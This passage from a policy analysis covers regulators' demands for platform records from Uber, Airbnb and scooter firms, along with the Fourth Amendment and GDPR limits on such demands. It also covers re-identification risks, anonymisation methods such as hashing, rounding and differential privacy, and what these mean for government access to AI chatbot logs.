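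Uber appealed, and so did the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network (RAINN), which represents victims. Two of the commission's judges mediated between Uber, RAINN and the commission's enforcement staff from March to July 2021. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting the Settlement Agreement* (2021) sets out their deal. Uber would pay a $150,000 fine, about a quarter of one per cent of the original fine. It would also pay $5 million into a state fund for victims of violence and $4 million for training, better reporting practices and an industry-wide review.

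Uber also agreed to hand over the date, time and place of each incident under seal, with codes instead of names. Commission staff could ask for a description of what happened in up to 15% of the incidents. For future incidents, Uber would ask witnesses whether the commission could contact them. Future requests for large sets of assault data would go to every ride-hailing company, and Chapman (2021) pointed out in *Uber's $59 Million Assault Data Fine Slashed to $150,000* that this included Lyft.

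The commission approved the settlement in December 2021, according to JURIST's *California regulator approves $9M settlement for Uber sexual assault reporting*. The proposed decision conceded that "a case could be made" for a larger fine. But Uber's constitutional challenges might have taken years to resolve, and the commission feared that changing the amount would undo the settlement. These practical reasons leave open whether $59 million was too much. Uber's answers were due 30 days after approval, and by then the incidents were two to five years old.

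### Were the demands excessive, and did they keep changing?

In its appeal, Uber (2021) argued that Mason had fined it for withholding names and then decided he didn't need them. It said it had never objected to providing anonymised data, and that Mason had let its motions wait for almost 11 months and then used the delay to calculate a daily fine. Uber also felt singled out, since no other company had received the questions. A spokesman warned that the fine might discourage others from publishing similar reports, according to Engadget's *California fines Uber for lack of cooperation on sexual assault claims*.

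Mason had already answered most of this. He wrote that a motion doesn't suspend a company's duty to obey an order, and that Uber could have used the commission's ordinary procedure for keeping information confidential. He had asked only Uber because only Uber had published such a report.

Uber was largely right to withhold the victims' names. The commission wanted to learn how companies handled complaints, which it could do without knowing who the victims were, and it eventually agreed to leave the names out. Uber had a weaker case for withholding the dates, times and places even under seal, because most of those would not identify anyone on their own. It argued that the order left no room for an anonymised version, but it doesn't seem to have tested that by submitting one to Mason.

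The daily fine is harder to defend because the commission controlled how long it took to rule on the company's motions, and each day of delay added $195,000. Mason was right, though, that a company shouldn't be able to stall an investigation by filing motions.

The warning about other companies is also worth taking seriously. If a company that publishes its safety problems faces questions that its silent rivals avoid, those rivals have good reason to stay silent. The settlement's promise to question the whole industry was a sensible response.

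Uber had also complained about growing demands for data elsewhere. In its first transparency report, Uber said it had given US agencies information on more than 12 million riders and drivers in the second half of 2015 and had often tried to narrow their requests, according to WRVO's *Uber Wants You To Know It's Tired Of Sharing Data With Regulators* (2016). New York's demands did grow, as the commission first sought data on pick-ups, then on drop-offs, and later on the positions of empty cars. In Los Angeles, Uber said it had to push LADOT to restrict which employees could see the data, and that LADOT eventually agreed.

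Those complaints have some merit, but they don't explain the refusals. In New York, Uber withheld the original, narrow set of records. In Los Angeles, it withheld live data on trip starts and ends, which its permit required it to share.

### What made Uber comply?

| Dispute | Sanction | What weakened it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2014–15 | Suspension of five bases; $200 fine for each | A sixth base; temporary licences during the appeal | The commission had the records by September 2015 |
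| Los Angeles, 2019–20 | Suspension of Jump's only permit | Vehicles stayed on the street during the appeal | Uber agreed to comply in March 2020 |
| California, 2019–21 | $59,085,000 fine; threat to suspend permits | An appeal that could have taken years | Coded data, a $150,000 fine and $9 million for victims and safety |

The best evidence that a revocable permit works comes from Los Angeles. Uber held out for months while its appeal protected it, then gave in within weeks of losing. Its bike and scooter subsidiary, Jump, had one permit for its whole fleet, so Uber had no other way to keep the fleet running. New York's suspension was just as severe on paper, but Uber could easily do without the five dispatch companies it applied to, because it had a sixth.

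San Francisco had no such permit to revoke, because the state licenses ride-hailing. Its city attorney had to go to court to get data on Uber drivers' illegal parking and other hazards. Uber argued that it had properly given the information to the state regulator, the CPUC, and didn't owe it to the city. A state appeals court ordered Uber to comply in May 2019 (Insurance Journal, 2019). A city that has no permit to revoke can therefore still get data, but it has to persuade a judge first.

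Rivals' compliance helped in New York and Los Angeles, since Uber could hardly call a demand unworkable when Lyft was meeting it. Compliance is much weaker evidence that a demand is fair. Lyft had testified against New York's trip-record rule alongside Uber, as Daus recalls, and it complied in Los Angeles while objecting on privacy grounds. Rivals' compliance also doesn't prevent every later refusal. Wheely, another ride-hailing company, challenged New York's rules in court and lost in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026), and has since appealed.

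Narrowing the request settled the California case. The large fine probably mattered less than it seems, because Uber had asked for mediation in August 2020, four months before Mason imposed the fine. It may well have increased what Uber paid to settle, but replacing names with codes removed the objection that had led victims' groups to side with Uber. Los Angeles got its data without narrowing its request, so a regulator with strong permit powers may not need to compromise, even when it should.

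All three cases involve Uber, which was unusually willing to fight, so a different company might have given in sooner or left the market. The regulators also had an advantage because the records still existed when the arguments ended. New York's case took three months just to get from the first request to a suspension, about three times as long as OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs by default.

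## When may a government lawfully demand users' records from a company?

Uber's objections in New York concerned both its own secrets and other people's privacy. American courts treat these as separate claims. A company can object to a search of its own records, and a customer can object that the government is using those records to search the customer. One claim may succeed where the other fails, as when Airbnb persuaded a judge in 2019 to block New York's demand for its hosts' details, while a scooter rider failed in 2022 to stop Los Angeles from collecting trip data.

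Both cases depended on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable" searches. A judge first decides whether the government carried out a search. If it did, the judge then decides whether the search was reasonable.

### What a company can object to

The starting point for companies is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. Los Angeles made hotels record each guest's name, address, length of stay and car, and keep the register on the premises for 90 days. Police could inspect it on demand and arrest an operator who refused. The Court struck down the inspections because operators had no "precompliance review", meaning a chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

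This requirement is easy to meet because nobody has to review a demand unless the hotel objects. The city could also have used an administrative subpoena, a written demand that an agency can issue without a judge's approval and that the recipient can challenge before complying. The Court struck down the inspections but left the duty to keep the register in place. A law requiring AI providers to keep their logs for longer should therefore raise fewer Fourth Amendment problems than one requiring them to hand the logs over.

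In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (Engelmayer, 2019), a federal judge in New York applied *Patel* to a much larger demand. State law bans most apartment rentals of under 30 days unless a permanent resident stays in the home, and the city wanted to catch hosts who broke it. In 2018 the city council ordered Airbnb and similar platforms to file monthly reports listing each short-term rental's address, the host's full name, phone number and email address, the number of days rented and the fees. A platform that left out a listing risked a fine of $1,500 or a year's fees from that listing, whichever was greater.

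The city argued that the platforms had no privacy interest in the data because it was about their hosts. Engelmayer answered that the registers in *Patel* were also about customers, the hotels' guests. A company has its own reasons to guard such records, since rivals could exploit a customer list and customers might leave a firm that disclosed it. Airbnb's privacy policy warned hosts that the company might have to give their details to the authorities, which could weaken a host's claim to privacy but not Airbnb's own.

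Engelmayer found that the law probably failed for two reasons. First, it offered no precompliance review. The city replied that the lawsuit itself was a review, but a general challenge to the law couldn't resolve one company's objections to one month's demand. Second, the demand was too broad. Airbnb had taken more than 700,000 bookings in the city in 2016, and the law would have required details of every one, whether or not anyone suspected the host. The city had previously sent the two platforms that sued only 15 targeted subpoenas, so it could hardly show that narrower demands had failed. Engelmayer also worried that the same logic would let a city collect every patient's medical records each month to look for billing fraud.

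The court found the law's safeguards insufficient, even though no official would enter the platforms' offices and the fixed list of data left officials no discretion to harass a company they disliked. The decision was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, but it weakens the case for requiring AI companies to send a monthly copy of their usage logs.

### Why a permit condition may fare better

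Like the Airbnb law, New York's trip-record rule demands records without any suspicion, and it covers every trip. Consent is one reason it might survive when the Airbnb law didn't. The rule in *Patel* applies only where the company hasn't consented, and a company that applies for a permit has agreed to its terms. Scooter companies also make money from public pavements, which gives a city an obvious reason to count the scooters they leave there.

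Permit systems usually also include hearings. In New York and Los Angeles, Uber could object before the penalties took effect, which looks a lot like precompliance review.

Courts also accept that companies in "closely regulated" industries can expect less privacy in their records. This might help a taxi regulator, whose licence holders have long had to keep trip records. But Engelmayer found such cases only for mining, firearms, liquor and junkyards, and in *Patel* the Supreme Court refused to add hotels, so a city would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

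A government that wanted regular usage data from AI companies could not rely on permits or a long history of regulation, so it would have to write a right to object into the law and explain why it needed each item. It could also make reporting a condition of something the companies want, such as a government contract, so that they would consent to reporting by accepting it.

### What customers give up

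Customers start from a weaker position because of the third-party doctrine, the US rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court established it in *United States v. Miller* (1976), where the government obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), where it obtained the numbers a man dialled from his phone. The Court held that neither was a search, because each customer had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on.

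The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained phone-mast records that logged a robbery suspect's location about 101 times a day. The Court held that getting a week or more of these records was a search, because they revealed far more about a person than a bank slip and he hadn't really shared them. A phone creates them automatically, and few people can live without one. But the Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

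### Why the scooter rider lost

Justin Sanchez rented scooters in Los Angeles to get to work and visit friends. In 2020, with lawyers from two civil liberties groups, he sued the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) over its demand for trip data. He claimed that the Mobility Data Specification (MDS) could locate a scooter to within 1.11 centimetres and that the city could easily work out who had taken which trip.

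LADOT tried to have the case thrown out, arguing that nobody had yet identified Sanchez. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed because he was objecting to the collection itself. Users could challenge a demand for AI logs on the same ground, without waiting for someone to misuse their data. But the court went on to hold that the collection wasn't a search (Hurwitz, 2022, *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot*).

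Hurwitz began with how the company got the data. Sanchez had opened an app, accepted a privacy policy and rented a scooter, knowing that the company would track the ride in order to charge for it. Lyft's policy also stated that the company might share location data with governments to comply with local law. He compared this to telling a taxi driver where to go, whereas a phone reveals its owner's location merely by being switched on.

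He next noted that MDS tracked each scooter, which a stranger might rent a few minutes later. A regular rider might take a different scooter each day, so the city received separate trips with nothing to show that the same person had taken them. He added that scooters were hardly indispensable to modern life.

The remaining argument was that the city could identify Sanchez by combining the trip data with other information. Hurwitz replied, quoting an earlier Supreme Court case, that "an inference is not a search". On this view, collecting anonymous data doesn't become a search just because someone might later work out whom it describes.

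The trial judge, Dolly Gee, had given a second reason for dismissing the case. She held that even if the collection was a search, it was a reasonable administrative search, meaning an inspection to enforce regulation rather than to investigate a crime. The appeals court did not decide that question because it had found no search.

### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police got a warrant ordering Google to reveal which phones had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google first sent data on 19 users without their names. It then sent two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

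In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the government had obtained data from Location History, a Google service that records a phone's position about every two minutes. It argued that this wasn't a search, because Chatrie had turned the service on himself and two hours of data was too little to matter. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three, with Justice Elena Kagan writing for five of the six justices in the majority. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

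*Chatrie* most weakens the idea that Sanchez gave up his privacy by choosing to rent a scooter. Kagan pointed out that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires a similar choice. Ordinary use of an app, such as Sanchez's, therefore doesn't count as sharing private information that the company may freely pass to the government.

Los Angeles could reply that a scooter company can't bill a rider without knowing where the scooter went, and that riders understand this. Google's customers were less well informed, because Google didn't tell them in its prompt how often it would record their location or how the government might get the data. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) lists when a customer has "truly shared" information among the questions the Court left open.

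The fact that people can live without scooters also matters less now. According to the government, only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History, and the Supreme Court still protected them. Justice Kagan saw no sensible way to decide how popular a service must be before its users have constitutional rights.

It is now harder to defend collecting scooter data on the ground that each ride is short, because even one trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private. Hurwitz had compared the data to a 1983 case in which police used a radio beeper to follow a car, but Kagan limited that case to crude technology and public roads. Scooters still mostly stay on public roads, whereas Google's Location History tracked phones indoors and could even show which floor they were on. Google also kept a continuous record of each person, from which police could pick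 any two hours, while Los Angeles had no such record of any rider.

The city's best remaining argument is probably that its data contain no names, but *Chatrie* complicates it. Google's first two batches of data had no names either, and the Court made no exception for them when it held that the police had conducted a search. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) had supported the government but advised the justices not to let anonymity at the early stages decide the matter. Police could ask a scooter company for a rider's name just as they asked Google. ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) noted soon after the Sanchez ruling that police might still need a warrant for one customer's records.

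Hurwitz's remark about inference settles less than it seems to, because the opinion it came from also rejected the idea that a search stops being a search when police must draw inferences from the results. That opinion was *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 case in which police pointed a thermal camera at a house. The Court rejected the idea again in *Carpenter*.

The result in Sanchez's case therefore looks more secure than the court's reasoning. A judge could still uphold the scooter mandate today on the grounds that the city gets no names and no continuous record of anyone, and that the trip data are the company's own billing records. It would be much harder to argue that riders lose all protection by agreeing to the company's terms.

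### How much room regulators still have

Scholars and the dissenting justices disagree about whether *Chatrie* is welcome, but both expect it to have wide effects. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, calls it the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century and expects a major rethinking of which kinds of data gathering need a warrant. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* argues that the third-party doctrine no longer applies to everyday digital services, including those that hold messages, health logs and browsing records. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the Court had formally ruled only on phone location and had left police to guess how the ruling applies to Amazon purchases and Google searches.

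Bulk demands can fail even when police seek a warrant. In August, Cushing (2026) reported in *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* that a federal judge in Mississippi had upheld the refusal of four warrants for "tower dumps", which reveal the phones that connected to a cell tower. The objection was that such warrants can't be specific enough.

Regulators have more freedom than police to demand records, because the Supreme Court tied its warrant requirement to searches for evidence of a crime. If collecting scooter trips is now a search, a city doesn't necessarily need a warrant, but it must show that the search is reasonable. That makes Judge Gee's unused second reason, that the scooter programme was reasonable, important, though another judge might look harder at whether the city needed every trip. LADOT didn't properly explain how the data would help. This didn't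 save Jump's permit, but it could lose the city a case decided on reasonableness.

The city would also have to keep its purpose separate from policing. In *Patel*, the Court said that warrantless searches may be reasonable when their main purpose is something other than general crime control. A transport department that routinely passed trip data to detectives would find it hard to argue that its main purpose was something else.

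Agencies often rely on subpoenas, and the rules for them are now uncertain. *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946) lets an agency demand documents that are relevant to a lawful investigation, as long as the demand isn't too broad or burdensome. Just Security's *No Warrant, No Problem* explains that lower courts have largely kept this lenient test, even though the Supreme Court has twice refused to say that a demand for documents is never a search. After *Carpenter*, a Lawfare article argued that there was good reason not to apply the old subpoena rules when a person has constitutional rights in data a company stores, but it expected the effect on criminal investigations to be fairly small.

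Precompliance review does little for users under any of these rules, because only the company gets the chance to object. As Just Security points out, companies have less reason than their customers to fight a subpoena and usually have no legal duty to tell customers about it. Uber fought hard against demands for trip data, but it had its own secrets to protect.

A court could settle some of this in Wheely's appeal against New York's trip-reporting rules, since the ruling against Wheely came before *Chatrie*.

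### Prompts, metadata and totals

Whether a government may lawfully demand AI logs will probably depend on which part of the log it wants. The case for protection is strongest for prompts and responses. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, and called it a personal journal that users could consult and edit. That description fits a chat history better than a list of map coordinates.

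Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have reached it through property law. He thought the data belonged to Chatrie because Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it. Many chatbots let people reread and delete their conversations, so their users could make the same argument.

A judge would probably consider a regulator's demand for identifiable chatbot conversations a search. A government lawyer would argue that this text is more "shared" than a location that a phone records in the background, because someone who types a question to a chatbot wants the company's system to read it. That argument has some merit, but an email provider's system also has to process a message to deliver it.

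Metadata, such as the time of a request, the account and the number of tokens, is more like the dialled numbers in *Smith*. But ZwillGen thinks the government may now need a warrant for some sensitive records other than the text of messages. IP addresses are one possible example, since they can help show where someone is. It is also hard to say whether the labels that providers' safety classifiers attach to conversations count as metadata or content. A company may store "self-harm" as a short code beside an account number, but someone who reads the code learns almost as much as they would from the conversation.

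Totals are the easiest records for a government to demand lawfully. No single user can expect privacy in the number of coding requests that a provider handled in March. The company could still object, because *Patel* protects business records whether or not they describe anyone. But a demand for a short list of totals, with a stated purpose, would avoid the breadth that troubled Engelmayer.

### Statutes that protect communications

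The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars providers of communication and remote computing services from giving customer records to the government unless the customer consents or the government uses an approved legal process. A chatbot that stores and processes customers' text on the company's servers looks like a remote computing service, but Congress didn't have chatbots in mind when it passed the Act, and a court might rule that it isn't one.

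Airbnb argued that New York's law conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. Judge Engelmayer found the argument plausible but unlikely to win, because the law told platforms to get their hosts' consent, which they could do through their terms of use. An AI mandate could also require companies to get their users' consent. This approach is riskier since *Chatrie*, because consent that satisfies the Act may not satisfy the Constitution. Google's users in that case had agreed to a service without learning how the government might get the data.

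Under California's own Electronic Communications Privacy Act, state agencies and cities must follow set procedures to compel a service provider to hand over communications, or to compel anyone other than a device's authorised possessor to hand over its data. That data includes the device's past and present locations. Sanchez argued that LADOT had broken the Act, but Hurwitz held that it didn't give him a right to bring that kind of lawsuit, so the court never decided whether the scooter mandate was legal under it. The state's attorney general can sue to enforce the Act. A California agency that wanted AI logs would have to plan for the Act, which doesn't apply to federal agencies.

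### Reports that make a company speak

A company may also object that a reporting requirement forces it to speak, which can violate the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies send the attorney general reports on their content rules. Each company had to say whether and how it defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and give statistics on the posts it had flagged in those categories. The court held that these parts of the law were probably unconstitutional because they made companies express opinions on controversial subjects.

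Neither a trip record nor a token count involves such an opinion. The risk in AI reporting comes from categories that require one. A regulator that asks how many conversations a provider considers "extremist" is asking for roughly what California wanted from X, even though the answer is a number. Asking how many accounts the provider closed or how many requests its filters blocked would be safer, because the company would only be reporting what it did, though the regulator would learn less about why.

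Airbnb made a different free-speech argument, that New York was forcing it to tell hosts they must consent to disclosure. Judge Engelmayer doubted this because Airbnb's privacy policy already told hosts something very similar.

### The European approach

In the EU, people's data stays legally protected after they give it to a company. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a regulator needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, such as a law that requires companies to report it. That law must be proportionate to its aim, and the regulator may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. Data about health or political opinions, which people often reveal to chatbots, gets extra protection.

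The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules in 2022 to a demand that resembled New York's. Latvia's tax authority had asked an online marketplace for details of car advertisements, including the sellers' phone numbers. The court held that the authority could make the demand only if the data was necessary for a specific purpose and the period covered was no longer than strictly necessary. Engelmayer had likewise objected that New York's law had no end date.

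The GDPR also continues to apply after the regulator receives the data. A European agency would have to justify collecting each item in an AI log and how long it kept that item, even if every provider had willingly sent the full log. If an American court finds that collecting the data was not a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't limit the collection any further, however much the government asked for.

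## Does removing names protect the people in the data?

Justin Sanchez lost his case partly because the scooter trip records Los Angeles received did not include riders' names. How well that protects a rider depends on what other people already know. If a record shows a trip from one street corner at 8:00 to another at 8:12, a stranger learns nothing personal from it, but a neighbour who saw the rider set off can use it to find out where she went.

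### New York's taxi codes

In 2014 Chris Whong obtained records of more than 173 million New York yellow-taxi trips through a freedom of information request and put them online. Each record gave the time and place of the pick-up and drop-off, but the city had put codes in place of the driver's licence number and the cab's medallion number, which appears on its roof sign.

The city made the codes with MD5, a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that is always the same for that text and hard to reverse. This protects a long, unpredictable password fairly well, but not a taxi number, because anyone can hash every possible taxi number and see which result matches.

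A software developer, Vijay Pandurangan, noticed the problem when one driver appeared to be doing an incredible amount of business. The driver's code turned out to be the hash of "0", so the trips were probably a data error. He then worked out how many real numbers there could be. Medallion numbers follow three patterns:

- one digit, one letter and two digits: 10 × 26 × 100 = 26,000
- two letters and three digits: 26² × 1,000 = 676,000
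- three letters and three digits: 26³ × 1,000 = 17,576,000

Pandurangan estimated that there were about 19 million possible medallion numbers (the exact count is 18,278,000) and about 3 million possible driver's licence numbers. Hashing all 22 million took less than two minutes, and about ten computers decoded the whole dataset within an hour. Public lists linked licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could have calculated a driver's gross income or guessed where the driver lived.

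A slower hash function would have made little difference. If each hash had taken a thousand times as long, one computer would still have finished in about 33 hours. Pandurangan suggested giving each driver and cab a random code instead, or encrypting the numbers with a secret key. Either method would have let researchers link each driver's trips without letting anyone calculate the driver's number.

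The data also exposed passengers, although it never included their names or even codes for them. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* matched trips to photographs of celebrities getting in and out of cabs. Such photographs often show the cab's number, as *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* points out, and the number and time together identify one trip, whose record gives the destination and fare. Random codes would have made this harder, but a photograph with a known time and place can sometimes identify a trip even without the cab's number.

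### How few places and times single out a person

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records showed which phone antenna's area each person was in, hour by hour. Four of these records, each giving a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

A rough calculation shows why so few sightings are needed to single someone out. Suppose one person in 100 is near a given antenna at a given hour. Among 1.5 million people, one sighting leaves 15,000 candidates, a second leaves 150, and a third leaves one or two. Real movements overlap more, because people who work together spend the same hours in the same place, so the number of sightings needed has to be measured from real data.

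One objection was that a bigger dataset would hide people better. El Emam had estimated that four points, each a place and time, would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this on three months of records for a million people. Two points singled out 69% of them, and four points singled out 98%. El Emam's method assumed that everyone who wasn't unique matched exactly one other person. When applied to a smaller sample of the same records, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million.

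Farzanehfar and colleagues used a model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. Their lower bound, which needs fewer assumptions, is 22% for four points and 87% for five. Even 22% is over four times the 5% risk that a United Nations data centre treats as acceptable.

These studies measured whether a set of points matches only one person's record, not whether anyone could tell whose record it was. The phone data also kept months of each person's movements under one code, so someone who knew four places a person had been could find all the other recorded places. With a scooter record that has no rider code, someone who knew one end of a trip could find only the other end.

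### Is scooter data anonymous?

Seven technologists and planners told the appeals court in Sanchez's case that the trial judge was wrong to call MDS data anonymous. One of them, John Clary, managed digital services for Austin's transport department and had co-chaired the Open Mobility Foundation's privacy committee. *Brief of Amici Curiae Seven Data Privacy and Urban Planning Experts* (Clary, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to link a trip to a rider.

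The easiest way to link a trip to a rider is to see the person ride. An observer, a doorbell camera or a tourist's photograph can record when and where someone rode past, in which direction and on which company's scooter. Two riders rarely match on all of these details, so the observation usually identifies one trip. The brief warned that a stalker who had seen a victim ride a few times could use MDS data to follow later trips.

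Other datasets can also help identify riders. Voter records, for example, list who lives at an address where a trip begins. Morgan Herlocker, a specialist in mobility data, used MDS data to find a midday trip from a high school in a conservative area to a block with a Planned Parenthood clinic. The brief also argued that people repeat their trips, so someone could link one rider's trips by their pattern even though MDS gives each trip a separate ID.

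The Open Mobility Foundation (2021) replied that identifying a rider was theoretically possible but that it knew of nobody who had done it with MDS data. The studies in the brief used phone, fitness-tracker and toll-road records. Herlocker never learned who the rider was. The trip started within a block of the school and ended within about a block of the clinic, so the rider might have visited neither.

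San Francisco's transport agencies, SFMTA and SFCTA, made a similar argument to the CPUC about ride-hailing reports in their *Joint Reply Comments* (2023). They pointed out that a row number identifies a row in a database, not the passenger. The reports had no rider ID that could link two trips by the same person.

The cities were right that the phone studies don't apply directly to scooter trips. The brief reasoned that two matched scooter trips supply four points, which would make a rider unique 95% of the time. But that figure assumes someone has already matched the trips, and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone could.

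The argument from observation is much stronger because it doesn't depend on statistics or history. Someone who sees a rider outside a house can find the matching trip record and learn that the rider went to a clinic. The lack of known cases is also weak reassurance, because few people had access to the data and someone who used it to trace a former partner would be unlikely to tell anyone. In its own privacy guide, the foundation told cities to "treat MDS data as sensitive personal data", which is better advice than treating it as anonymous.

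### Rounding and suppression in Chicago

Chicago receives detailed ride-hailing records and publishes a less precise version. The first release, in April 2019, rounded times to the nearest 15 minutes, fares to the nearest $2.50 and tips to the nearest dollar, according to MeriTalk's *Chicago publishes ride hailing app data*. It replaced each address with one of the city's 866 census tracts. A passenger who left at 8:07, paid $13.40 and tipped $2.20 would appear as a trip at 8:00 with a $12.50 fare and a $2 tip.

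The city also hides the tracts when two or fewer trips ran between the same pair of tracts in the same 15 minutes, and gives only the "community area" at each end, one of 77 larger districts. The 866 tracts form about 750,000 possible pairs, and with 96 time windows a day, there are roughly 72 million combinations of pair and time. Most of these must have few trips or none, so the rule affects many trips.

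In *Ride-Hailing Data Suppression and Exclusion Strategies Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, Mucci and Erhardt (2022) measured the rule's effect on weekday trips from November 2018 to February 2020. The rule hid the tracts for 20.21% of trips, all within the city. Another 13.72% began or ended outside Chicago. In the south and west, which tend to be poorer, the rule hid the tracts for more than half of trips because fewer people there used ride-hailing at any one time.

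Most researchers had dropped the hidden and out-of-town trips. This made the average trip look shorter and cheaper than it was and undercounted trips in low-income neighbourhoods. An analyst could keep the hidden trips by using community areas throughout, but would lose detail for the whole city. A regulator checking whether companies neglect poor districts would have the least detailed data for those districts.

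Rounding times makes companies' reports harder to check. In 2023 the CPUC asked whether to round the times in old ride-hailing reports to 15 minutes, 30 minutes or an hour. SFMTA and SFCTA's *Joint Opening Comments* (2023) objected that nobody could then calculate how long a passenger had waited. California reimburses companies for wheelchair-accessible rides only if they meet response-time standards, so the commission would have had to trust the companies' own figures. Rounding can also hide mistakes. Daily totals revealed that one of Uber's 2020 files was missing two weeks of data, which monthly totals would have hidden.

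Chicago's rounding protects passengers from people who download the public file, but not from city staff, who still have the original data. A company could round the data before sending it, but then the city wouldn't have the detail either.

### Minimum groups and deletion

Chicago's rule requires a minimum group size. Privacy researchers call the general idea k-anonymity, where k is the number of people who share the same identifying details. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* applies it to the places a phone user visits most, which usually include home and work. If k is 1, anyone who knows those places can pick out that person's records.

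A larger group protects people less when its members have something else in common. Suppose three people leave one tract at about 8:00 and all go to a tract that contains little except a hospital. A neighbour who knows that a woman left at 8:00 learns where she went without knowing which trip was hers. Comparing two releases can also defeat the rule. If a city reports 11 regular riders in a district one month and 10 the next, anyone who knows that only one resident moved away in between can tell that this resident was a regular rider.

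Deleting records early protects people from later leaks and unforeseen demands for the data. The International Transport Forum recommends that agencies keep personal data only as long as they need it, and that enforcement staff keep data only on actual violations. But an agency that deletes trip records after a month can't investigate a complaint about an older trip or notice a pattern that takes a year to appear. Deletion also doesn't help once the data is public. New York could not recall the copies of its taxi file that people were sharing on BitTorrent.

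### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they know. The publisher adds random noise to the result, and the definition sets how much the noise must hide. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of results S,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

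Including one person's data can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely as it would have been without that person. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but noisier results.

Suppose a city wants to publish how many people took a scooter to a clinic last week, counting each person once. The true count is 10 if a particular woman went and 9 if she didn't. The city sets ε at 0.69, which makes e^ε almost exactly 2. It then randomly adjusts the count before publishing it. There is a one-in-three chance that the count stays the same, and each additional step up or down is half as likely as the one before.

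| Published count | Probability if she went (true count 10) | Probability if she didn't (true count 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 12 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

In every row, one probability is twice the other. After seeing a published count of 10, someone who had thought there was a 50–50 chance that she went could raise that estimate only to two in three, even if they knew about the other nine people.

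The published count is within two of the true count five times out of six. An error of two hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it is 20% of a count of 10. Data on small groups is therefore less reliable here too, though the noise doesn't delete it.

The protection also weakens as the city publishes more counts. If ten counts each include the woman, with fresh noise in each, the factor of 2 can grow to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An agency therefore has to set a limit on total ε in advance and stop publishing counts when it reaches that limit. If the city counts trips rather than people, someone who made 20 trips can change the total by 20, so the city needs 20 times as much noise to give that person the same protection.

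To protect respondents' privacy in the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau withheld some figures and swapped households between areas, according to the National Academies' *Census Data Field Guide for Transportation Applications* (2025). It adopted differential privacy for 2020. Wines (2022) reported that the 2020 census placed 14 people in a Chicago block that is entirely a bend in the river. This error would mislead anyone who needed data on that block, though it is harmless to a planner studying the whole city.

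Differential privacy suits planning and published statistics. It can't support a fine for one badly parked scooter, because it is designed to hide whether any single record is in the data.

### Why conversations are harder to anonymise

A city can round the times and locations in trip records and still have useful data, but there is no obvious way to do the same with chatbot conversations. People paste CVs, medical results and signed emails into chatbots, and deleting the account name leaves all of that in place. Software can search for names, phone numbers and addresses, but it may miss other identifying details, such as a woman's mention that she teaches Latin at the only school on a small island.

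In 2006, AOL released about 20 million web searches from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Chatbot conversations are usually longer than searches and reveal more about the user, so they are probably easier to trace to a person.

### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs

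The largest known test of de-identified AI logs came from a private lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations that might show the chatbot reproducing their journalism. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026).

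In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and belonged to people who weren't part of it. It offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It also said retrieving and anonymising so many logs would be a heavy burden.

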